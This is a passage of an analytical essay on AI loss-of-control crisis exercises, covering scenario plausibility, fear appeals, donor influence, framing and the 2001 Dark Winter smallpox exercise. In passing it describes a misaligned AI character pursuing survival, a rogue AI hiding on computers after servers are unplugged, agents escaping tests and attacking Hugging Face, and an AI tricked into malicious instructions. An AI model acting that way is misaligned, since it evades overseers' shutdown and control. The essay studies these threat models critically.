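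Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. On average, they ranked his having killed an employee as less likely than his having killed an employee to keep him quiet, although the first includes every case of the second. Robot Insurgency, in which the agents have no known motives, may be slightly less persuasive for that reason than a story like *AI 2027*, where each step gives a reason for the next.

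Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of all five is only 33% (0.8⁵). A player who accepted every step could easily leave thinking the chance of the whole scenario is closer to 80%.

Critics can make the reverse mistake. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios lead people to judge an outcome that needs a series of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. If there were 20 independent routes to a loss of control, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Nobody could write a convincing exercise about any one of them, and a sceptic could dismiss all 20 as far-fetched. The improbability of a particular script is therefore weak evidence that the danger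 is small.

Explaining the rule to players may not help much. Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 students a betting problem about rolls of a coloured die, along with a right and a wrong argument for choosing between the bets, and 76% picked the right argument. A similar argument was much less effective for a problem built around a description of a person, which crisis exercises resemble more than they resemble the die problem.

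Tversky and Kahneman write that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on a probability, but can be "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate one. RAND's stated purpose of preparing without predicting is consistent with this, but players may still use the scenario on their own to judge how likely the outcome is.

### Does frightening people work?

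A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change what people think or do by showing them a danger. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments on fear appeals in what they believed was the most comprehensive meta-analysis on the subject. It covered experiments conducted between 1962 and 2014, reported in 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. The University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) quotes Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, as saying that fear appeals nearly always work and that there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

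Other researchers disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which opponents argue that frightening messages make people defensive and very rarely succeed. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved people's attitudes to vaccination, their intentions and their willingness to pass the message on. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated. It compared a tetanus flipchart that contained a fear appeal with one that didn't, and uptake was the same.

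This suggests that an official frightened by a crisis exercise may form new opinions and share them with colleagues without acting any differently. That would disappoint an organiser who wants a response plan written, but it would matter less to one who wants the subject discussed in Washington.

The comparison has an obvious weakness. A vaccination leaflet is short, gives readers no chance to object, and ends with something simple to do. Players in an exercise can object to what they hear, but they may find no action that helps, as many did in the second turn of Robot Insurgency. Fear can also work without being fair, since a health service that exaggerated even a well-understood danger like tetanus could be both effective and alarmist.

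### Adler's afternoon as the AI

Steven Adler titled his account of playing the AI in the *AI 2027* exercise "A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk". He credits the game with giving him a sense of what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, not with convincing him that AI could be dangerous. He writes that, like many AI researchers, he believes nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want.

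That came from the experience more than from an argument. Adler had to pursue his character's survival at a table of about a dozen people, including an American president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. He could have read in an essay that a self-preserving AI would look for allies and weak points, but in the game he had to look for them himself.

How much Adler should have learned from the game depends on the belief. If a player finds a way to gain power that had not occurred to him before, he can write it down as an ordinary argument, and people who never played can judge whether it would work. The game is weaker evidence that real AI systems will want to protect themselves, because the dice gave Adler's character that motive. A feeling that such a system would be hard to stop falls somewhere in between, because it depends partly on how well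 the human players did and what the facilitator allowed.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* shows how players can come to believe in the ending they played through. Its author recalls another exercise based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures. The AI went rogue openly, and the players responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging the servers. This took them a few months, and the author writes that "we lost" because by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere.

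But the game seems to have stopped before the AI won. At the end, the players largely agreed that the superintelligence would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find some way to expand its power. The defeat was therefore at least partly a forecast, made by people who had just spent hours watching an AI get the better of them. The forecast may be right, and anyone can examine the claims it rests on, such as that a superintelligence could run on a few computers and that governments would need months to find it. But "We tried unplugging it and lost" sounds like a test result, so it is more persuasive than those claims should be without further evidence.

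Real events can have the same emotional effect. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who had read about AI risk for years. In 2022 a list of reasons for pessimism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI will kill everyone, seemed intellectually convincing to this writer but "didn't feel that real". The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made the risk feel real. A shaken player may describe a change of mind in almost the same words, but the player was reacting to something that an organiser had written or a group had imagined, not to something that agents had done.

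### Levine against Schelling

RAND's researchers were arguing about vivid games long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling (who later won the Nobel prize in economics) and William Jones circulated drafts within RAND debating *crisis games*, which simulated confrontations such as those over Berlin and Cuba. Levine, Schelling and Jones's *Crisis games 27 years later* (1991) republished the exchange because Levine thought the issues were still relevant. A Horse of Peas' blog post about the exchange, *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), explains that such crises suited gaming because two superpowers mattered far more than anyone else, events moved fast, and nuclear weapons had made earlier military experience a doubtful guide.

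Levine's first worry was that players would mistake a plausible scenario for a probable one, because the scenario they had played would seem more real than those they hadn't. The experiments on imagined elections and invasions of Poland, done years later, suggest that he was right. He also objected that games combine "ersatz history" with "ersatz people", since the scenario departs from real events and the players differ from the leaders they represent. Third, he warned that if a game's result resembles a confirmed policy conclusion, there is "a substantial chance that it will be so ...".

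The complaint that players are poor substitutes for the people they portray is weak for run 4 of RAND's recent Robot Insurgency game, in which every player had worked in government, but strong for run 3, which had nine junior analysts. It also applies to anyone who plays a superintelligence, since nobody has experience of being one.

Jones answered the complaint about history by arguing that a designer could get a plausible scenario for three or four years ahead from today's newspapers, adding "only tomorrow's equipment". Disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably still be there. He said only that he could think of worse methods, such as refighting the last war. RAND's AGI games use much the same method, combining today's politics with the AI of a year or so from now. The method worked better for Cyprus because the dispute was the main subject in 1964 and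 the equipment was a detail, whereas people disagree about the equipment itself in a loss-of-control exercise.

Schelling defended games by pointing to what they can do that a person thinking alone cannot. A Horse of Peas recounts that he defined a game as having at least two separate groups of decision-makers, neither of which fully knows what the other is planning or has decided. Such groups can bluff, threaten and misunderstand each other. One analyst, or a team working together, can't produce real misunderstandings on purpose.

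Schelling made the point again in a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. He argued that people, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot list the ideas they would never have, so somebody else has to do the unexpected thing. He also noted that players can try out policies they wouldn't want to be responsible for proposing, and can criticise their own governments while playing a role.

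This is a strong argument for Intelligence Rising and the *AI 2027* exercise, in which rival teams keep secrets from each other. It is a weaker one for Robot Insurgency, which is hardly a game by Schelling's definition because the players sit on one committee and the agents follow a script. All four groups decided in the second turn to seek China's cooperation, but no player represented China, so none could refuse on its behalf.

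Another of Schelling's arguments does apply to RAND. Someone who hides a face in a picture can't judge how hard it is to find, and has to show the picture to somebody else. Scenario writers can't judge how hard their own clues are to spot, either. In May 2026, OpenAI staff saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, a clue that seems obvious now. An exercise that gave players the same scattered reports, without telling them it was about a loss of control, could show how obvious the clue was at the time.

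Levine's and Schelling's claims are mostly compatible, because Schelling was explaining where new ideas come from and Levine was explaining how people mishandle them afterwards. Some players in the Washington game, for example, may never have thought of a superintelligence hiding on a few computers while governments unplugged the servers. Thinking of it was useful to them, but the scenario may now seem more likely to them than it should.

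## How sponsors and framing affect trust in an exercise

People who read an after-action report usually didn't attend the exercise, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who did. They can at least look up who paid for it and how its organisers presented it.

### Where the money comes from

Smith and colleagues say that RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AI started the Robot Insurgency research itself and paid for it with RAND's operating income and gifts. The eight donors and donation advisers they list include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures is the couple's own foundation, so two of the eight rely largely on their money.

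RAND says its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", but that assurance doesn't mention the choice of scenario. RAND's claim to have started the research independently partly addresses this, though researchers who depend on gifts can choose their own topics knowing which ones their donors care about. The report's two peer reviewers were colleagues of the writers, so outsiders are also relying on RAND to check its own work.

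The Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within the effective altruism movement, first funded the research on Intelligence Rising, and Ramana Kumar, an individual donor, later contributed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list every client by type and report that clients paid for 22 of the 43 games. University courses paid for seven of those, more than any other type of client. AI companies had four games and paid for two.

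This only weakly supports the idea that the AI industry funds the game, although the list doesn't give the fees, and a company may have paid much more than a university. Facilitators received a fixed rate for paid games and often worked for free, so they had no obvious financial reason to prefer one ending to another. But a designer who wants repeat business still has a reason to keep clients happy.

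### One network of donors

Critics who see a single donor network behind AI warnings usually point first to Open Philanthropy. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit the foundation had effectively created. The foundation had also given tens of millions of dollars to think tanks that advise the government on AI.

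RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. That September, he joined a five-member trust that oversees Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had been an early investor. Matheny had earlier been the founding director of a Georgetown University think tank that got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy.

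Critics worry that officials hear the same warning from a congressional aide, a think tank and a witness at a hearing without realising that one foundation supports all three. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the focus on cataclysmic risk was "speculative science fiction" and bordered on "fearmongering". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for a licensing system that only the biggest AI companies could satisfy.

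One episode gives this argument some support. In the month of RAND's first grant, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups. Alstott said that about 40 congressional staffers had already seen it, stressed that it was "not a RAND report", and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, explained that the document wasn't final. The email shows that a RAND researcher was promoting a policy while RAND was taking money from a foundation with an interest in the subject, but not that the foundation asked for the proposal.

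*The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, said that some RAND employees, too, worried that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy.

The argument has since spread well beyond its original critics. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz sent Matheny a letter demanding an account of RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz claimed that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. That claim is easy to check and relevant to RAND's influence. But Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and combined the complaint with a theory about government censorship.

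Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, who was then advising President Trump on AI, had cited Weiss-Blatt's research on the network. Weiss-Blatt traces much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, and puts their total spending at more than $1 billion. Crozier (2026) made a similar accusation in the *Washington Examiner* in September, in an article titled *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

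RAND and the funders reject the charge. Hiday said RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said many of the people it funds don't particularly share its concern about catastrophic risks. He also argued that licensing would burden large companies most, because smaller ones build less dangerous systems and would be exempt. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

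Moving the shares answers the suspicion that Moskovitz wants to get richer. It does less to answer the suspicion that his charity has an interest in Anthropic's success, because the charity will have more to give away if the shares rise. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) applies this worry to the whole field. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Much of the independent scrutiny of AI companies may then depend on what investors think those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face incident.

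The people who publicise the network also have interests. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that allies of the "accelerationists", who want AI to develop quickly, went to work in the media to point out the influence of effective altruists on Democratic staff. The grants are real despite these interests, but they don't make the warnings false.

The exercises have some sponsors in common, but the connection is looser than "one network" suggests. Tallinn gave money to RAND and co-founded CSER, where Avin worked on Intelligence Rising. The Long Term Future Fund belongs to the same movement as Open Philanthropy. If RAND's players and Intelligence Rising's designers agree that governments are unprepared, a reader shouldn't treat their views as two independent pieces of evidence.

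However, the two groups' recommendations show little sign of a donor's instructions. RAND's players wanted faster attribution and tougher infrastructure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want governments to examine whether nationalising AI companies might be necessary and to set up the legal options in advance, which an investor trying to protect a stake in Anthropic is unlikely to have asked for.

### What a sponsor's interest can explain

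A sponsor's interest is no reason to reject a particular finding. For example, players in Robot Insurgency said they lacked a good list of the infrastructure to unplug first. Anyone with access can ask the Department of Homeland Security whether the government has such a list, and the answer doesn't depend on who funded RAND's exercise.

The interest can help explain why the game was about rogue agents. Suppose a foundation receives ten proposals for crisis games, five about runaway AI and five about AI systems that wrongly deny people benefits or jobs. It funds four of the proposals on runaway AI and one of the others. All five teams run their games and report their findings honestly. A civil servant who reads the results will see four reports on runaway AI and one on wrongful denials, and may conclude that experts consider runaway AI four times as important. The foundation never influenced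 a finding, so every team could truthfully publish a statement like RAND's.

RAND's scenarios fit this pattern to some extent. In 2023, Open Philanthropy funded its work on advanced AI and biosecurity, and its later games include one about runaway agents and one about an AI-generated virus. But RAND has studied wars and national emergencies for decades and might well have chosen both subjects anyway. The Washington Examiner points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. In that case the money changes nobody's mind but lets people with one view run many more games than people with another. To find out how much the money mattered, an outsider would need to know which scenarios RAND considered and dropped, and why.

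Knowing the sponsor also helps a reader decide which recommendations to examine more closely. Many of the Robot Insurgency players noted that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might need partnerships with AI companies to analyse a rogue system quickly. This is probably the idea in the report that could earn Anthropic the most money, but it is also sensible, because the people who build these systems know them best. Some players suggested that the government build its own capability instead. A reader who knew about Moskovitz's investment would have good reason to ask which option RAND pursued afterwards.

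### The three witches

Stephen Downes-Martin is a research professor at the US Naval War College with more than 30 years' experience of wargaming. *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2014) compares the game director's superiors, the senior players, and the sponsor to the witches who led Macbeth to ruin. All three often try to change a game's design, sometimes during play. Few of them are experts in game design, and they may have a stake in the result.

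Downes-Martin's examples are less sinister than one would expect from the donor-network argument. In one major wargame, someone senior in the director's own organisation and an officer from the sponsor's staff insisted on changing the design halfway through, over the director's objections. The sponsor lost information it needed, and nobody could compare play before and after the change. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the exercise during play. The director lacked the skill and courage to object, and the change damaged the results for the sponsor, a serving four-star.

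Some sponsors arrive wanting "to advocate some preconceived answer", and Downes-Martin considers any attempt they make to influence the design a conflict of interest. Others don't know what they want. When one sponsor's staff told him their boss's top priority, he refused to continue until he had met the boss, who flatly contradicted them.

Downes-Martin's remedy is for the director to question the sponsor in person for about an hour before designing anything, asking what the sponsor wants, why, why the sponsor doesn't have it yet, and when the sponsor is leaving the job. The director then writes up the objectives in one to three pages for the sponsor to sign or correct. In his earlier speaker's notes, *Your boss, players and sponsor* (2012), he adds that the director may end up telling the sponsor to use something other than a game. If a superior orders a change during play anyway, the final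 report should record who wanted it and how it affected the results.

The best protection against pressure from a sponsor is what Downes-Martin calls *mission funding*, where the sponsoring organisation doesn't control the money for the game. RAND comes fairly close to this. No client ordered Robot Insurgency, and donors to a research centre can't easily threaten to cancel one afternoon's exercise, though they can decline to give again.

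When the chief executive decides how to spend a grant, as with the two that RAND received in 2023, the donor has less opportunity to interfere with a game, but the chief executive has more. Politico described Matheny, RAND's chief executive, as a luminary of the effective altruist community. A donor who trusts the person in charge has little need to ask for anything. There is no evidence that Matheny altered the scenario or that those grants paid for it, but a rule against interference by donors would not cover interference by a chief executive who agreed with them.

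Smith and colleagues say in a footnote that they made small changes to the scenario and the players' options between runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency, to sharpen the discussion in light of earlier runs. This is normal when developing a game, and much less harmful than a change during play. But it makes the four runs a little harder to compare, and "sharpen" could mean removing either a confusing sentence or an option that let players avoid the dilemma. A list of the changes would show what it meant.

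Clients of Intelligence Rising often both sponsor the game and supply the players. When an AI company buys a session for its staff, it pays for a game that is critical of its own behaviour, and it might prefer a version in which companies look responsible. The designers seem to have resisted any such pressure, since they report that companies in the game often put safety second. Comparing how the 22 paid games and the 21 unpaid ones ended would be a more direct test, although students and insurance companies might play differently regardless of who paid.

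Downes-Martin also cites three conditions that were present in nearly all known cases of scientific fraud. The researchers thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects to repeat an experiment exactly. All three could apply to people who run loss-of-control exercises, but they also apply to a great many honest researchers, so meeting them doesn't show that someone is likely to commit fraud. They are still a reason to keep better records.

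### What readers do with a funding statement

Medical researchers have tested how much a study's sponsor lowers readers' trust in it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent American physicians summaries of invented trials of invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the funding statement named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (a government agency), or was missing.

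The physicians could tell good trials from bad ones, and were much more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But when a summary said that a company had funded the trial, they rated the same methods as less rigorous and had less confidence in the results than when the summary had no funding statement. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with government funding. If 50% of physicians were willing to prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, about 34% would be willing after an identical company-funded trial.

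Some scepticism was reasonable, because company-funded drug trials tend to report more favourable results. But the physicians marked down the most rigorous trials as well as the weakest, and a rigorous trial gives a sponsor much less room to influence the result. Policymakers could make the same mistake by discounting a carefully recorded game because its donor is unpopular.

Disclosure can also affect the person who discloses. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When the guessers learned about this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't correct for this enough. Perhaps some advisers felt that the warning gave them permission to exaggerate.

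Neither experiment involved an AI exercise, and nobody seems to have run a comparable one that did, so the results may not carry over. A physician reading about a drug trial can look at the number of patients and the choice of comparison group. The reader of an after-action report usually has only the organisers' summary, and might give the funding statement more weight. But the funder's name could also have less effect, because few officials will recognise Good Ventures, whereas every physician recognises a major drug company.

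An inexpensive experiment could test whether a sponsor's name affects trust in an exercise. Researchers could send a few hundred congressional aides the same two-page account of a crisis game, with a funding statement that named Coefficient Giving, the Department of War, an AI company or nobody. If the aides' ratings of the methods differed depending on the statement, the sponsor's name would be the reason. A second version of the experiment could also vary how well the game was recorded, to see whether good records make up for a sponsor that readers distrust.

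### China as the attacker

On a Tuesday in July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran a war game in which members of two House committees and their staff responded to AI-assisted Chinese cyberattacks on the United States. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* names three Republicans and two Democrats among the players.

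The scenario begins in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan, which might be a bluff, a blockade or the start of an invasion. American analysts suspect Chinese hackers of attacking the ports, railways and airports that the armed forces would need. Some attacks use AI to interfere with logistics and routing systems, or to spread misinformation. In the last attack, the attackers try to trick an AI system into following malicious instructions. The players must decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that own them, and whether moving troops would deter China or make the crisis worse.

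This is misuse, not loss of control. Robot Insurgency opens in a similar way, but its players said that an attack by a rogue AI, unlike a Chinese one, would call for rapid cooperation with Beijing. A member of Congress who played only the CSIS game would practise getting American forces past Chinese hackers, while one who played only Robot Insurgency would practise calling Beijing. The choice of attacker can therefore favour a particular policy towards China even if the organiser doesn't recommend one.

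The CSIS game also rests on an uncertain premise. American intelligence agencies had said earlier in the year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 and still preferred to gain control of it without force. But people seldom call a game about Taiwan fearmongering, partly because it has better precedents. US officials say that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, has spent years getting into American transport, energy and water systems. A scenario about runaway AI agents had no comparable precedent before July 2026.

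Familiarity probably matters as well, because officials have planned for war with other countries throughout their careers and need less explanation of a hostile government than of hostile software. That makes the China game easier to accept, but not more likely to be accurate. Before reporters had to leave the room, Representative Michael McCaul told the other players that China was "three to five months behind us" in AI, which he thought was not very long. A player who went in believing that could easily come out wanting American companies to move faster, and a game in which every AI attack comes from China gives that player no reason to reconsider.

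Defense One doesn't report who paid for the event. Critics who think donors are relevant when the attacker is a rogue AI should also ask who paid when the attacker is China, since defence companies and AI companies could both gain from the fear of falling behind.

### Titles and the language of security

A title can bias how people see a scenario. An insurgency is an organised rebellion, so "Robot Insurgency" suggests that the machines have a cause. But the agents in RAND's scenario have no known motives, and robots are only a small part of what they attack. The title could also spoil the exercise, because in the first turn players have to work out who is responsible, and anyone who sees "Robot Insurgency" on the invitation already knows. "Unattributed Cyberattack" would be duller but wouldn't reveal the answer.

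It's hard to know how much an exercise's title matters once people are playing. It probably matters more to people who never read the report, because they may see only the title and a headline. RAND's organisers don't always choose frightening words, since they called their series as a whole "Infinite Potential".

Presenting AI safety as a matter of national security affects who takes part in an exercise and what they discuss. RAND's players sit on a committee of the National Security Council, and RAND invited current officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. People in those jobs naturally think about attribution, deterrence and foreign governments. If the same scenario were set in a meeting of state governors or hospital directors, the players might spend the first hour on keeping people supplied with water.

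The designers of Intelligence Rising have an extra reason to use this language. Gruetzemacher told Axios that governments can still prioritize AI safety if it falls under a broad definition of national security. He mentioned that Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the results remained to be seen. Choosing words that an audience will listen to is ordinary persuasion. It isn't deceptive if the speaker believes them, and a runaway AI that attacked the power supply would certainly be a security problem.

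National security language can undermine the designers' lesson that countries should cooperate, because officials usually associate national security with secrecy and staying ahead of rivals. The designers' recommendations urge governments to coordinate on safety, but also tell decision-makers to consider Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will become "the ruler of the world". A president who took that remark seriously might sign a treaty, or might spend another $200 billion on winning. The designers could measure the effect by describing the game as a safety exercise to half the groups and a security exercise to the other half, then comparing how often each half negotiates.

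### AI companies rehearse the backlash

AI companies are also preparing for a disaster, but mainly for the political reaction to it. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately gaming out a revolt by the public and politicians. They expect the trigger to be a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The cause could be a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's tests, or a criminal who finds a new use for an existing model.

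This is close to the opening of Robot Insurgency, and RAND also calls its games "Day After" exercises. But RAND's players ask how to stop the attack, while the companies' planners ask what Congress will do next. The planners assume that Democrats will move quickly to shut AI down but will struggle because many members of Congress don't understand the technology, the economy depends on AI investment, and people have already downloaded models that no government can recall. The companies are concentrating on educating members of Congress. Their executives know that regulation can't pass yet and want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a catastrophe.

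An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for different circumstances and don't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

Critics and supporters of loss-of-control exercises could both use this story. Supporters can point out that the people closest to the technology are taking a disaster seriously in private, where they have less reason to perform. Private rehearsals are better evidence of what executives believe than a speech about extinction would be, but they are still weak evidence that a disaster is likely. If a company stood to lose $500 billion in a shutdown and put the chance at only 1%, its expected loss would be $5 billion, which is enough to justify spending a few afternoons on the problem. The rehearsals also stopped being entirely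 private once insiders discussed their fears with a reporter.

Critics such as Kayser-Bril can point to the companies' plan to influence legislation. If executives expect their products to cause a catastrophe but put most of their effort into lobbying, their preparation protects the companies more than the public. Rehearsing for a backlash isn't improper in itself, since an airline plans for both a crash and the press conference after it. People would object if the airline neglected maintenance, but Curi's report doesn't show how much the companies are spending on preventing the attack.

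Readers should ask different questions about a game depending on who organised it. When RAND's players call for partnerships with AI companies, a reader may reasonably take it as advice from people who wouldn't profit directly. The same recommendation from OpenAI's planners would be a sales pitch, even if the advice were equally good. A call for a compulsory "kill switch" on advanced AI would be more persuasive from a company than from a campaign group, because the company would have to bear the cost. Curi reports that the idea has some industry support, though experts doubt that anyone could switch off every AI system.

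RAND and the companies are preparing for the same crisis, and both evidently think that a plan written in advance could matter a great deal in the first week. RAND publishes its players' recommendations and its donors' names, so outsiders can compare the two and argue about them. Outsiders can't do that with the companies' rehearsals, and can't tell whether the executives worked on restoring the water supply or on drafting a bill.

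## Earlier crisis exercises accused of exaggeration

Critics accused crisis exercises of exaggeration long before anyone simulated losing control of AI. For some of those older exercises, enough has happened since to check whether they did exaggerate.

### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve prominent Americans met at an air force base outside Washington to play the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies ran the exercise, called Dark Winter, with CSIS and the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security. Donald Henderson, who led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, had founded the Hopkins centre three years earlier to warn about biological weapons. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. More than 100 people watched,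 including journalists.

In the scenario, attackers secretly released the virus in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta, infecting 3,000 people. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and the council had only 12 million doses. It met three times over a fictional two weeks. At the first meeting it chose to isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. By the third there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and no vaccine was left. The players asked for a worst case and were told that 3 million people could be infected and 1 million dead within seven weeks, by early February.

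The organisers were open about wanting to change minds. Lakoff writes in *Unprepared*, a history of how governments prepare for epidemics, that they wanted to make senior security experts more aware of the threat and to "catalyze actions" that would improve prevention and response. Lakoff also writes that no decision could have averted the disaster. But the game's designers, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that they worked the players' decisions into the story as far as possible, so that key decisions affected the outcome. Both accounts may be right, if a good decision could slow the epidemic but not stop it. A congressional committee chairman who saw a video of the exercise asked his staff how the council had finally controlled the outbreak, and they told him that it hadn't.

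### Ten new patients for every old one

The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. If 3,000 people catch smallpox in the attack and every patient infects R more, the nth round of spread produces 3,000 × Rⁿ new patients.

| People each patient infects | New patients in the third round | All patients, including the first 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 81,000 | 120,000 |
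| 5 | 375,000 | 468,000 |
| 10 | 3,000,000 | 3,333,000 |

Raising the rate from three to ten makes the third round 37 times as large. The designers also assumed that 30% of patients would die, which gives about 1 million deaths at a rate of ten and 36,000 at a rate of three.

Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, attacked this assumption in a report for the US Army War College. According to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2006), he wrote that ten was three times the historical average and that officials and experts had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk of bioterrorism for a decade.

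Other researchers mostly found lower rates too. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), a study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used a rate of three infections per patient and said even this was notably higher than most historical averages. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The first patients infected a median of two people each, and in more than two-thirds of outbreaks they infected three or fewer. A British estimate was higher, at four to six. According to CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*, the British researchers thought the low estimates ignored how many people were already immune, and that estimates of ten to 20 came from unusual outbreaks.

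The designers called ten a conservative figure. Duffy (2003) explains in a magazine retelling of the exercise that they started with 34 outbreaks in which a traveller brought smallpox into a country free of it. They narrowed these to the 24 that happened in winter, when the virus spreads best, and then to the six most like their scenario. In those six, the next round had between ten and 19 cases. They gave particular weight to the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, where doctors missed the disease until it had spread widely. Lakoff thinks they chose that outbreak because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely rate.

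The review by Bhatnagar and colleagues partly supports the designers. When doctors failed to recognise the first case, it led to a median of five further cases, compared with one when they did. In hospital outbreaks with an unrecognised first case, the median was 15. American doctors in 2001 had almost never seen smallpox, so the designers could defensibly assume a high transmission rate at the start of a surprise attack.

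The worst-case projection kept the transmission rate at ten even after the whole country knew about the epidemic, which is much harder to defend. In Yugoslavia, the first carrier infected 11 people, and there were about 140 more cases before anyone identified the disease. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) gives a total of 174 infections, which leaves about 23 after that. New cases therefore fell by more than 80% in the next stage of the outbreak the designers relied on. Yugoslavia still had vaccine, while the players had run out by their third meeting, but the designers' own example shows how quickly the rate can fall.

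Barrett, an anthropologist, thinks the players missed a more useful lesson. Kosovo had 5% of Yugoslavia's population but 71% of the cases. Its mostly Albanian inhabitants had fewer and worse clinics than the rest of the country, and up to 30% were unvaccinated. The Dark Winter briefings left this out, along with the outbreaks that other countries had contained quickly. Players who knew about Kosovo might have asked which American towns had no clinic.

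Years later Randall Larsen, one of Dark Winter's chief architects, dismissed criticism of the transmission rate as irrelevant, because the purpose was to see whether the country was prepared. In RECOIL OFFGRID's *Operation Dark Winter* he remembers the rate as three, although it is ten in every published account.

Larsen has a good case on the vaccine shortage. Meltzer and colleagues found that stopping past outbreaks took a median of 2,155 doses per case. If 3,000 people are infected at the start and each infects three more, there are 12,000 cases after one round, and stopping the outbreak would take about 26 million doses. Even if each infected only two, the country would need about 19 million doses and have 12 million. The ratio comes from much smaller outbreaks and may not hold in a large one, but the finding that the United States had too little vaccine didn't depend on the disputed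 transmission rate. The CDC team, using the lower rate, recommended a stockpile of 40 million doses.

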